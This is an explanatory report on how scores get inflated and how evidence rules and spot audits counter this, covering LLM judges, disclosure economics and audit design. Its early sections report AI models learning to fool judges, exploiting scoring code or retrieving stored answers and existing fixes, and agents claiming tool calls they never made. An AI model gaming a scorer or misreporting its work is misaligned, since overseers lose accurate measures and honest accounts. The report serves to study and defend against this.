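A judge's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts as right. Before training, this rate was 65%. Of every 1,000 answers, 209 were right and 791 were wrong. The judge accepted about 201 of the right answers and about 515 of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of 72%. After training, the false positive rate was 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

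The pass rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning at length. A model free to reason got 84% right before training, and its gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The 74-point gap in the main experiment is therefore close to a worst case. It applies to work that the system mostly gets wrong, where an organisation most needs the judge to be right.

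Changing the judge helped only a little. Judges from other model families, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers after it. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A panel of three judges from different families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. The wrong answers that fooled the trained model's judge had tidy working but bad arithmetic, and they were shorter than before, so the model had not just learned to pad them.

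Inflation was common in these experiments but did not always occur. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model as both writer and judge, three of five runs showed inflation.

Selecting outputs, without any training, also inflated scores. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of a set of programming problems and kept the one the judge scored highest. The judge accepted 47% of single programs chosen at random and about 88% of these winners, but the share that passed real tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Almost none of the winners' lead was real, compared with half in the bell-curve example. This may be because on many problems nearly all 16 programs were wrong, or nearly all were right, which left little difference in quality for any scorer to find.

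### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tested two ways to make the judge more careful, using 128 of the maths problems and a model that had already learned to fool the judge. In the first, Zhou told the judge to solve the problem independently, with the candidate's answer in view, and to reject the answer if uncertain. This lowered the false positive rate from 0.89 to 0.719. In the second, Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The false positive rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the candidate's answer.

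Gozel calls the second method *commit-first judging*. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The first method's false positive rate of 0.719 is far above that limit, so the candidate's answer must have been influencing the judge's, whatever the judge's instructions were.

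For the training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented inflated scores, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

In its present form, commit-first judging needs a task with an answer that software can match, which rules out most essays and CVs. It also needs a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for the winner of 16 from 38 to 23 percentage points with one of the larger judges, but the gap grew from 59 to 64 points with the smallest judge, which got most of its own solutions wrong. Zhou's study has a single author and uses models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

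Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested commit-first judging with stronger models. Gozel first examined the default judge settings in eight widely used software frameworks. None of the 24 settings where the method could apply used it, and nine had the judge reason step by step with the candidate in view, which Zhou had found to work badly.

Gozel then ran one of these default judges, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, in a loop that wrote small Python programs. The loop wrote 96 programs in total, eight per round, and used the two best from each round as the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from the judge and half from tests that the loop could use. Gozel counted a program as overrated if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a second set of tests that the loop had no access to.

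| Task | Overrated programs out of 96, default judge | Overrated programs out of 96, commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging time intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

The two numbers in each cell come from two separate runs. Two other tasks showed no overrating because the model wrote correct programs from the start.

In the interval task, a program has to join intervals that touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3. The winning program also joined 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge identified the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. None of the tests that counted towards the score could detect this fault.

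Commit-first judging removed the problem on this task because the judge's own solution was right. On the duration task, the judge's solution wrongly accepted badly formed text. In one commit-first run, the final programs had a score of 0.99 but a correctness of 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution. The other run recovered to a correctness of 0.958. Both runs with the default judge ended fully correct, so both commit-first runs produced worse final programs.

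Even the success on intervals may be less reliable than the two zeros suggest. In a separate test, Gozel asked the judge to solve that task three times, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in three, two runs would both start from a correct solution only one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to establish the rate, but another run could plausibly have locked in the interval error.

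Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, solved the interval task in all three attempts. With the default settings, it overrated only four of 96 programs. An organisation therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is the best judge for every task. Before using a model as a judge, the organisation can have it attempt some of the tasks and check its answers. This check cost Gozel about 15 pence for the larger model and 3 pence for the smaller one.

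The experiment covers only four short programming tasks, found overrating on just two, and ran most conditions once or twice. Gozel is the sole author and is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The paper reports that none of the four tasks met the inclusion rule Gozel had set in advance. The experiment is good evidence that commit-first judging can backfire, but little evidence of how often it does.

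### AI systems that exploit the scorer

The programs in Gozel's loop were attempts at the task that happened to contain a fault that led the judge to score them higher. An AI system that can run commands and read files can also raise its score by finding the answer key or changing the code that computes the score. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as reaching a high reward through an unintended solution.

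METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave early examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or interfered with the set-up of a task instead of solving it. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so METR concluded that they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted. Wahi found a similar problem in production, where AI agents whose true rate was 68% scored 100% by reading stored answers.

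Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, measured how much looking up answers adds to scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. After Cursor hid the code's change history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

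Cheating raised Opus's score by less than the number of retrieved answers suggests. If the 63% applies to the whole first score, Opus retrieved the answers for about 55 of its 87 percentage points, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them, apparently because it could solve most of those tasks anyway. Composer lost 21 points, so the inflation had made the two models look closer than they were.

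Some measurements depend mainly on how cheating is counted. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The estimate is longer when runs with cheating count as successes than when they count as failures. The longest figure is more than 20 times the shortest, so a single number for this model means little without the counting rule.

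Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan published rates for leading models, on 1 December 2026 according to the news site Albeu. The rates below are from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
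| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so the order of the three lowest models could easily change on other tasks. One scenario in 25 is 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scoring. The choice of scenarios is much less likely to explain the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%. That difference means that two models with the same score on a test with loopholes may have earned it in very different ways.

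## Evidence requirements: making a claim count only with proof

An *evidence requirement* is a rule that a claim counts towards the score only if an admissible record supports it. This makes it harder to gain points just by adding a skill to a résumé. The rule works if proof is harder to get for people whose claims are false, even if it does not detect lies.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose an employer gives 10 points for professional experience with SQL. The applicant has to make a claim precise enough to check, such as "used SQL in a paid job for three years" rather than "good with data". The employer also has to decide in advance which records it will accept as proof, for example a reference from a former employer, a certificate or a test result.

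A reviewer or a program then checks that the record concerns the same person, skill and period as the claim. A payslip from a bank proves that the applicant worked there, but not that they wrote any SQL.

Different kinds of claims need different proof. Dated sales figures can support "sales rose while I ran the team", but "I raised sales" also needs some reason to think that sales would otherwise have been lower. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which proposes a standard record for the reasoning of AI systems, therefore classifies each claim before testing it. The record has fields for the claim, the evidence offered, the evidence still missing and the verdict.

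If the record matches, the employer awards the points, perhaps all 10 for a reference and fewer for a certificate. If there is no record, the employer can award fewer points or none, or send the case for review.

Suppose 100 applicants claim the experience and 60 have it. Of those 60, 42 can prove it, and none of the other 40 can. That leaves 58 people without proof, of whom 18 (31%) are telling the truth. Rejecting all 58 claims would deny those 18 people credit for experience they have, while accepting all 58 would give credit for 40 false claims.

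- With no points for an unproven claim, 18 capable people lose 10 points each.
- With partial credit, the employer could match the points to the 31% chance that the claim is true and give 3.1. But these points are free to anyone who makes the claim. If another 100 people make it falsely, the chance falls to 18 in 158, or 11%, and the right credit is only 1.1 points.
- With review, 58 cases at 20 minutes each take about 19 hours.

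Chang and Chang's design includes the third option. In their invented example of a flood rescue, a model confidently predicts, on weak evidence, that a plan will succeed. The system holds the plan, requests a drone observation and then approves a different route. Chang and Chang have not yet tested the design in practice.

### Who controls the evidence

Evidence is generally harder to fake when the claimant has less control over it.

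| Kind of evidence | Who controls it | Example | What a false claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The claimant | A line in a CV | Typing a sentence |
| Supplied document | The claimant, once someone has issued it | A certificate uploaded as a PDF | A convincing forgery |
| Third-party record | Someone else, who sends it directly | A former employer's confirmation | An accomplice or a false entry at the source |
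| Reproducible result | The assessor | A supervised SQL test | A way to defeat the test |

The same certificate moves from the second row to the third if the employer gets it from the issuer instead of from the applicant. A third party's record is weaker evidence if that party gains from the claim, as a doctor might when recording a patient's illnesses brings in money. Reproducible results also have limits, since some AI systems have passed tests by finding the stored answers.

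The ranking concerns faking, not relevance. A bank's record of someone's salary is hard to fake but says little about their SQL.

### The Danish tax experiment

Taxes provide good evidence on how much this control matters. Employers report wages to the tax authority, but for many other kinds of income the authority has only the taxpayer's word. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed a field experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

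The audits of the first year's returns showed almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. In a hypothetical case where third parties reported 95% of all income, and people hid none of that but 40% of the rest, overall evasion would be only 2%, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that nearly everyone was honest.

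Both an audit in the previous year and a threatening letter raised self-reported income. Neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter. An organisation with a limited audit budget would therefore probably gain most by auditing claims supported only by the claimant's word.

Kleven and colleagues also used jumps in Denmark's tax rates to test whether people evade more when they have more to gain. Higher marginal rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance and other changes in behaviour. Evasion seems to have depended more on the opportunity to cheat than on how much people could gain.

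The experiment randomised audits and letters, but not who reports the income. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may be more willing to cheat, which would account for part of the gap in evasion. Auditors can also miss income that leaves no record, such as cash wages that the employer never reports. Even so, a gap between almost no evasion and a substantial rate is hard to explain by differences in honesty alone.

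The result may be weaker for job references, because a former manager who exaggerates in one usually loses nothing. Employers usually have a legal duty to report wages, and under-reporting costs them money when they can deduct wages from their taxable profits, as they often can.

### When silence counts against the claimant

An evidence requirement separates true claims from false ones when

cost of proving a true claim < value of the points < cost of faking proof

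where the cost of faking includes any penalty the cheat expects. Suppose an interview is worth $500 to a candidate, a genuine certificate costs $10 to send and a forgery costs $600. Honest candidates send the certificate, and the others do not bother to forge one. If the interview is worth $2,000, forgery pays.

When proof is reliable and easy to provide, an assessor can also learn from its absence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the contents but can choose how much to reveal. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, a seller who says nothing probably has an empty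 box.

The same reasoning applies to test certificates. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and everyone can send a certificate for free. If the employer assumes that people who send nothing have the average score of 75, everyone with 80 or 90 sends their certificate. The average among the rest is then 65, so people with 70 send theirs too. Only people with 60 are left, so the employer can safely assign that score to anyone without a certificate. Economists call this *unravelling*.

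In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism" towards anything the salesman withholds, which makes it best for the salesman to reveal everything. The model assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Grossman also assumes that information is easy to communicate and verify. A doctor can name the medical school they attended, but a patient cannot easily check the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world".

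Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive or some people have none. A silent person may then have nothing to disclose, or news not good enough to justify the cost, as Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) explain. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* also finds that unravelling fails when listeners do not know whether the speaker has the information.

Suppose 40% of the applicants never took the test, though they would have had the same spread of scores as everyone else. Now people with 60 or 70 can hide among them. The average ability of everyone without a certificate is

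(40 × 75 + 15 × 60 + 15 × 70) / 70 = 70.7

People who scored 80 or 90 still send their certificates because they gain by doing so, but people who scored 70 do not send theirs. Of every 70 people without a certificate, 40 never took the test and so have hidden nothing. If the employer still gives everyone without a certificate the lowest score of 60, it underrates those 40 people by an average of 15 points.

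Genuine evidence can also mislead if the claimant selects it. Milgrom considers a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown.

An employer who asks applicants for three samples of work gives an advantage to those with more work to choose from. If the quality of a person's work follows a bell curve, the best three of ten samples average about 1.07 standard deviations above that person's usual standard. Someone with only three samples has to submit all of them, and on average these will match their usual standard. The employer can remove this advantage by asking for a list of all recent work and choosing three samples from it.

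### Evidence rules for LLM judges

Developers can apply the same idea to an LLM judge by requiring it to support every score with a passage, a log entry or a record of a *tool call* (a request from an AI system to other software). *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that does this for student essays. Before marking starts, the system converts the general marking scheme into a checklist and assigns each item a type of evidence and a rule for using it. The items include whether the essay uses relevant evidence from its sources and whether it explains how that evidence supports its position. The system then uses the checklist, unchanged, for every essay in the run.

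Requiring a judge to quote a résumé passage for each qualification it credits should make it harder to overlook missing qualifications, as some of Roy and colleagues' résumé scorers often did. To credit a missing qualification, the judge would have to invent a passage or stretch the meaning of a real one. Software can catch an invented quotation by searching the résumé for it, but a search cannot show that "worked alongside the database team" is poor evidence of SQL skills.

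A quotation therefore shows that the text exists, but it doesn't show that the judge understood it. The judge that gave a program a perfect score because of a bug had cited the right line of code.

One way to test whether a judge has read a passage correctly is to change the passage's meaning while keeping most of its words, for example from "led the database migration" to "watched the database migration". If the points stay the same, the judge is probably responding to the topic rather than the claim. Another way is to give a second judge only the criterion and the quoted passage, without the first judge's score or explanation, and ask whether the passage meets the criterion. This can reveal that the first judge read too much into the passage, but it will miss a sentence elsewhere in the document that contradicts it.

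Logs allow a stricter check for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, tested agents for finance, healthcare and coding. Some claimed to have recorded or updated information without calling the tool that does it, and some skipped required compliance checks. Their final answers looked helpful, so a judge that read only those answers could miss the failures. Software can compare an agent's claim with the log, and the result does not depend on the judge's opinion.

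Scores for broader qualities, such as safety or success at the task, still depend on the judge. Bousetouane tested 47 combinations of task area, agent and judge, with ten 50-turn conversations for each. The five judges were models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. All had to base their scores on observable evidence, but the smallest gave a median score of 7.76 and the largest 6.27. The judges did not all score the same agents under the same conditions, so differences between the agents may explain part of this gap.

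Some comparisons did match the conditions, setting agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 against agents built on the earlier Opus 4.7. The four larger judges scored the newer version higher, by a median of 0.80 to 1.73 points. The smallest judge scored the older one higher by 0.60, though in only one matched pair. Even with evidence links, judges may therefore disagree about which agent is better, as well as about how good each one is. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the testing tool and did not compare these scores with those of human experts.

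A log proves only that something happened. If an agent learns that running a compliance check earns points, it could run the check and ignore the result. The log also has to be outside the agent's control, because a log the agent can edit is just the agent's own account of what it did.

### Cheap forgeries

If AI makes false documents cheaper, an evidence requirement can stop working even if the rule stays the same. In the earlier example, a forged certificate cost $600 and the interview was worth $500. If software cuts the cost of forgery to $20, a cheat gains $480.

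Written explanations are especially easy to fabricate. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, in which an LLM assistant checked authors' answers to a checklist about their papers. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could game it by inventing justifications.

Forgeries also make checking less productive. You and colleagues define the effective cost of verification as

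cost of the check / decisiveness of the evidence

where decisiveness runs from just above 0 to 1. Suppose an office receives 200 documents a week, each takes half an hour to check, and staff have 100 hours. If decisiveness is 0.9, the effective cost is 33 minutes per document, and in their model the office can verify 90% of them. If better forgeries reduce decisiveness to 0.3, the effective cost is 100 minutes, and the office can verify only 30%.

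In the model, the correlation between the scores and true quality is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where q is the share of cases that the assessors verify. The ratio r is the variance of the errors in unverified scores divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 1, the fall in q from 90% to 30% lowers the correlation from 0.995 to 0.82.

This formula probably understates the damage. You et al. describe reviewers who either verify a paper or do not, but in the formula every score is a blend of verified and unverified judgement. If each score is entirely one or the other, the (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.77.

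The best defence against forgery is to get the evidence from its issuer instead of the claimant. Even a perfect forgery of a certificate is useless if the employer asks the university directly. A digital signature gives much the same protection by showing who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, although the issuer's statement could still be false.

AI can also make checking easier. You et al. want conferences to use it to test the evidence in papers, for example by comparing a paper with its code, instead of predicting what score a human reviewer would give. Their argument is theoretical, and whether AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of forgery will vary by kind of evidence.

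### Honest people without papers

A strict evidence requirement can make equally skilled groups appear to differ widely in skill. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 60 people in each have the required skill. If 90% of the skilled people in one group can document it, 54 get the points. If only half of the skilled people in the other group can, perhaps because they worked informally or their former employer closed, 30 get them.

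When people struggle to document true claims, having the assessor collect the evidence is better than lowering the standard of proof for everyone, which would let more false claims through. For example, when employers report wages directly to the tax authority, workers do not have to find their own payslips. An employer can also offer a supervised test to anyone without a certificate, which helps people who taught themselves the skill. Tests cost money and some people perform badly in them, so it is better to accept either a test or documents than to require a test from everyone.

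### Skills that are hard to document

Evidence requirements also favour claims that are easy to document. An applicant can easily prove that they attended a training course, but not that they are patient or have good judgement. If only documented claims earn points, people have a reason to collect certificates instead of improving at the job.

Evidence that is quick to check can still be inefficient if it proves little. The formula from You and colleagues divides the time needed to check evidence by its decisiveness. If a certificate of attendance takes two minutes to verify but has a decisiveness of only 0.02 as evidence of skill, the result is 100 minutes. For a 60-minute work test with a decisiveness of 0.8, the result is 75 minutes, which makes the test more efficient.

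A seller can sometimes offer a guarantee instead of documents about past work. Grossman points out that a buyer cannot easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily see whether it breaks down. A warranty against breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one, so offering one is evidence of quality. Similarly, a software contractor could agree to fix any faults for free for six months. Guarantees work less well in hiring, because results also depend on managers and colleagues, and few applicants could afford to guarantee their own performance.

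## Spot audits: how many to do, whom to pick and what penalty deters

Proof only helps if somebody examines it, and examining every record is often too expensive. A *spot audit* is a close check of a sample of scored cases, which the organisation picks without consulting the people it scores. Federal auditors, for example, check samples of the diagnoses that US health insurers report. Audits can deter people from inflating their scores and help the organisation estimate how many scores are inflated, but these two purposes need different numbers of audits.

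### When faking stops paying

In the game between the Jury and the Contestant, the Jury could respond to an easily faked feature only by giving it less weight or ignoring it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) also lets the organisation choose how likely it is to detect a fake and what happens to the people it catches.

In their main example, a loan applicant falls just short of the threshold. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection is worth 0. The applicant can earn a credential, which costs 0.6, or overstate their assets, which costs 0.2. Someone caught faking loses the acceptance and also pays a penalty of 1, which makes them worse off by 2 than if they had got away with it. If p is the probability of detection, the applicant's options are worth:

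- earning the credential: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4
- faking: 1 − 0.2 − 2p = 0.8 − 2p
- doing nothing: 0

If the detection probability is 5%, faking is worth 0.7, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, faking is worth nothing, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant's choice switches at 20%, where both options are worth 0.4.

In general, faking stops when

probability of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from faking over the next best option

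In the example, the gain is the 0.4 that the applicant saves by faking the credential instead of earning it. If earning it cost 1.5, the applicant would rather give up. The gain from faking would then be 0.8, and deterring it would require a detection probability of 40%. The audit would also lead this applicant to stay away rather than improve.

The same condition applies to a candidate who could take a $4,000 course or spend $20 rewording a CV with false claims, if the only penalty for being caught is losing the interview. If the interview is worth $10,000, faking saves $3,980, and a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the interview is worth $500, the course is not worth taking, so faking gains $480 and the employer would have to detect 96% of fakes. Losing the interview is a weak deterrent in this case because the candidate would not have had it without faking. Adding a penalty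 that costs the candidate $2,000, such as a ban on future applications, reduces the required detection probability to 480/2,500, or 19%.

These are probabilities of detection, which are lower than the share of cases audited unless the auditors recognise every fake. If they recognise half, the organisation has to audit 40% of cases to have a 20% chance of detecting a given fake.

Every claim that people can fake also has to be checked often enough to deter lying. If the lender checks only assets, the loan applicant will overstate their income instead, at a cost of 0.3. Deterring that takes a detection probability of 15%, because faking income saves only 0.3. When different people can fake different, overlapping sets of claims and the number of inspections is capped, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation of inspections is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves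 every large case quickly. With only a few types of claim, an exact solution is practical.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti support their results with proofs and simulations, not data on real applicants. Their model assumes that people know the probability of detection and weigh it correctly. If the organisation keeps its audit policy secret, people respond to what they think the probability is. In the Danish tax experiment, letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income, which supports the general idea that the threat of an audit deters misreporting.

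### Why some gaming remains

People differ in how much they lose when they get caught. A licensed accountant may lose a career, while someone who never plans to apply again loses little more than the application. If everyone gains the same from faking, a uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose first.

Suppose 900 people would each gain 0.4 from faking, and their losses if caught are spread evenly between 1 and 4. A 10% chance of detection deters almost nobody, since only a loss of 4 is large enough. A 20% chance deters everyone who would lose at least 2, which is 600 people. Raising it to 30% deters another 200, and raising it to 40% deters the last 100.

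Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of detection probability costs $15,000 and stopping one person from faking is worth $100. The last 10 points then gain only $10,000. The best detection probability is about 28%, at which about 124 of the 900 people still fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show more generally that deterring everyone makes sense only when audits cost almost nothing. So an organisation that still finds some gaming can't conclude from this alone that its audits have failed.

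This calculation leaves out the benefit of catching people who fake anyway. If the organisation values that benefit, the best audit rate can be higher, because extra audits catch more of the people who weren't deterred, or lower, because deterring someone is worth less if an audit might have caught them anyway.

### When more auditing does harm

An audit can also wrongly flag an honest applicant, for example because a former employer has lost its records or the auditor misreads a document. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an audit policy that catches a share p of fakes also flags a share αp of honest applicants, where α is between 0 and 1.

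Suppose that α is 0.1 and that 600 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. The other 400 cannot become qualified but can fake it at a cost of 0.2. If acceptance and the penalty have the same values as before, the unqualified applicants stop faking once the probability of detection reaches 40%.

| Probability of detecting a fake | Fakes accepted | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
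|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| 20% | 320 | 12 | 668 |
| 40% | 0 | 24 | 976 |
| 80% | 0 | 48 | 952 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 940 |

Beyond an audit rate of 40%, nobody is left to deter, so further audits only harm honest people. If the penalty and the error rate are both high enough, qualified applicants may stop applying. The organisation should therefore aim for the lowest audit rate that deters faking, though it has to estimate that rate.

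The organisation also has to choose between frequent checks and heavy penalties. A 20% chance of losing 2 and a 4% chance of losing 10 deter faking equally well in this model, because only the chance multiplied by the penalty matters. The second policy needs fewer audits and flags fewer honest people, but does far more damage to each one it flags. An organisation that doesn't bear this damage will prefer the heaviest penalty it can impose.

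Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate what a planner who counts the damage would choose. If the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the loss L, the best loss is

L = √(2(qα + c) / (κqα))

where q is the share of applicants who are qualified, c is the cost of detection and κ is the weight on the harm. With q = 0.6, α = 0.1, c = 0.1 and κ = 1, the best loss is 2.3. The gain from faking does not appear in the formula. If that gain doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the planner should leave the penalty alone and double the detection probability, from 17% to 35%.

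### Whom to audit

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) shows why auditing the people with the highest scores or the most impressive claims can fail. In its model, an agency knows some facts about each person and relies on the person's word for others. The agency publishes its scoring rule and announces how it will audit. Everyone who scores above the threshold gets the benefit, but anyone an audit catches lying loses it and pays a fine.

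Suppose 200 people pass, half with scores between 70 and 80 and half above 80, and the agency can afford 50 audits. If it audits only the higher half, those people face a 50% chance of an audit and the others face none, so a liar can avoid an audit by claiming just enough to score 75. If it picks 50 people at random from all 200, everyone who passes faces a 25% chance, whatever their score.

The best policy in this model is to audit at random, with equal probability, everyone above the threshold who could have got there by lying. There are two exceptions:

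- The agency should not audit anyone who would have passed whatever they reported. If an applicant's verified test results alone are enough to pass, a lie would gain them nothing.
- It should always audit a report that cannot be true, such as 15 years of paid work from someone whose records show that they are 20.

People below the threshold also escape auditing, because they have gained nothing. Such audits can find undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

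If a is the probability of an audit, c is the fine and the benefit is worth 1, a liar gains 1 − (1 + c)a on average. With 50 audits for 200 suspicious passes, that gain is zero or less when the fine is at least three times the value of the benefit. With no fine, the agency would have to audit everyone. This is the earlier deterrence condition for someone who can lie without spending money or effort, has no honest way to pass and is certain to get caught in an audit.

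The problem is harder when the agency has a fixed number of places, because catching one liar gives the place to somebody else. Each person's chance of winning a place, and so their gain from lying, also depends on what others report. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best audit policy is then NP-hard in general. Auditing all the winners with equal probability is a reasonable substitute. With B audits, k places and a fine of c, the gain from lying exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k, or by nothing if that number is negative. With five audits, 20 places and a fine of 3, the number is zero, so no other policy would reduce the gain from lying further.

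Estornell and colleagues assume that lying takes no effort, whereas Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let some lies take more effort than others. A lender could therefore treat people equally by picking them at random, but look harder at the claims that are easiest to fake, such as assets in the earlier example.

### Several checks on the same claim

An organisation that cannot afford one thorough check may combine several weaker ones. If each of K checks detects a false claim with probability s, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

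(1 − s)^K

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, uses the share of false reports that pass every check as an upper limit on gaming by AI agents that report on their own work. This assumes that an agent doesn't benefit from a false report if any check detects it. If three independent checks each catch half of all false reports, 12.5% get through. With ten such checks, about 0.1% do.

Even then, the limit applies only to undetected false claims as a share of all claims made. They can make up a larger share of the claims the organisation accepts. If 90 of 100 claims are false and 12.5% of those get through, the organisation accepts about 11 false claims and 10 true ones.

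The bigger difficulty is that checks often aren't independent of the score being checked, because they rely on the same document or on people and software with the same blind spots. The marks that the three AI models gave university essays agreed more closely with one another than with the lecturers' marks, so a second model would have repeated some of the first one's mistakes.

Suppose one false claim in five rests on a forgery good enough to fool every check, and each check catches 62.5% of the others, so that it still catches half of all false claims. Three checks now miss 24% of false claims, nearly twice as many as the formula predicts, and even ten miss 20%. A fourth reader of the same certificate would hardly help, but asking the university named on it or giving the applicant a supervised test probably would.

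### How many cases to check

The number of random audits needed depends on how common inflated scores are. If 10% of scores are inflated and the auditors recognise every inflated score they check, 30 audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 2% are inflated, that chance falls to 45%.

| Share of scores inflated | Chance that 30 audits find at least one | Chance that 100 audits do | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
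|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |

Finding nothing in 30 audits is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the true rate were 9.5%, 30 audits would still find nothing 5% of the time, so the organisation can rule out only rates above 9.5% with the usual 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is 10% for 30 audits and 1% for 300.

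Less careful auditors need larger samples. If they recognise only half of the inflated scores, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the chance that 30 audits find at least one inflated score drops from 96% to 79%.

Estimating how often scores are inflated takes more audits than finding a single case. If three of 30 audited scores are inflated, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If 30 of 300 are inflated, the interval narrows to between 7% and 14%.

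For measurement, the number of audits matters much more than the share of cases audited. Thirty audits are about as informative for 100,000 scores as for 1,000. Deterrence depends on the share. An organisation that audits 30 of 10,000 people gives each a 0.3% chance of being audited. To deter the loan applicant in the first example, it would have to impose a loss of 133 times the value of acceptance. If it scored only 50 people, ten audits would give the 20% chance that deters this applicant. But if five of the 50 scores were inflated, those ten audits would have only a 69% chance of finding at least one.

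All these calculations require a random sample. Auditing the most suspicious cases will usually find more inflated scores per audit, but the share found is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. An organisation can split its budget between targeted and random audits, and use the random ones to estimate the overall rate. These audits check whether scores match the evidence. To check whether scores are predictive, the organisation has to compare them with later outcomes.

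### Who pays the auditor

Even a well-chosen sample is of little use if the auditor benefits from finding nothing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

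For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and wrongly cleared far fewer plants. The new system also led plants to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

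An auditor of automated scores has more room to be generous without anyone noticing than a pollution auditor does, because two honest auditors may disagree about an essay or a CV, while pollution can be measured again with an instrument. A company that chooses the auditor of the scoring software it sells has much the same conflict of interest as the plants in Gujarat.

### Appeals in Texas

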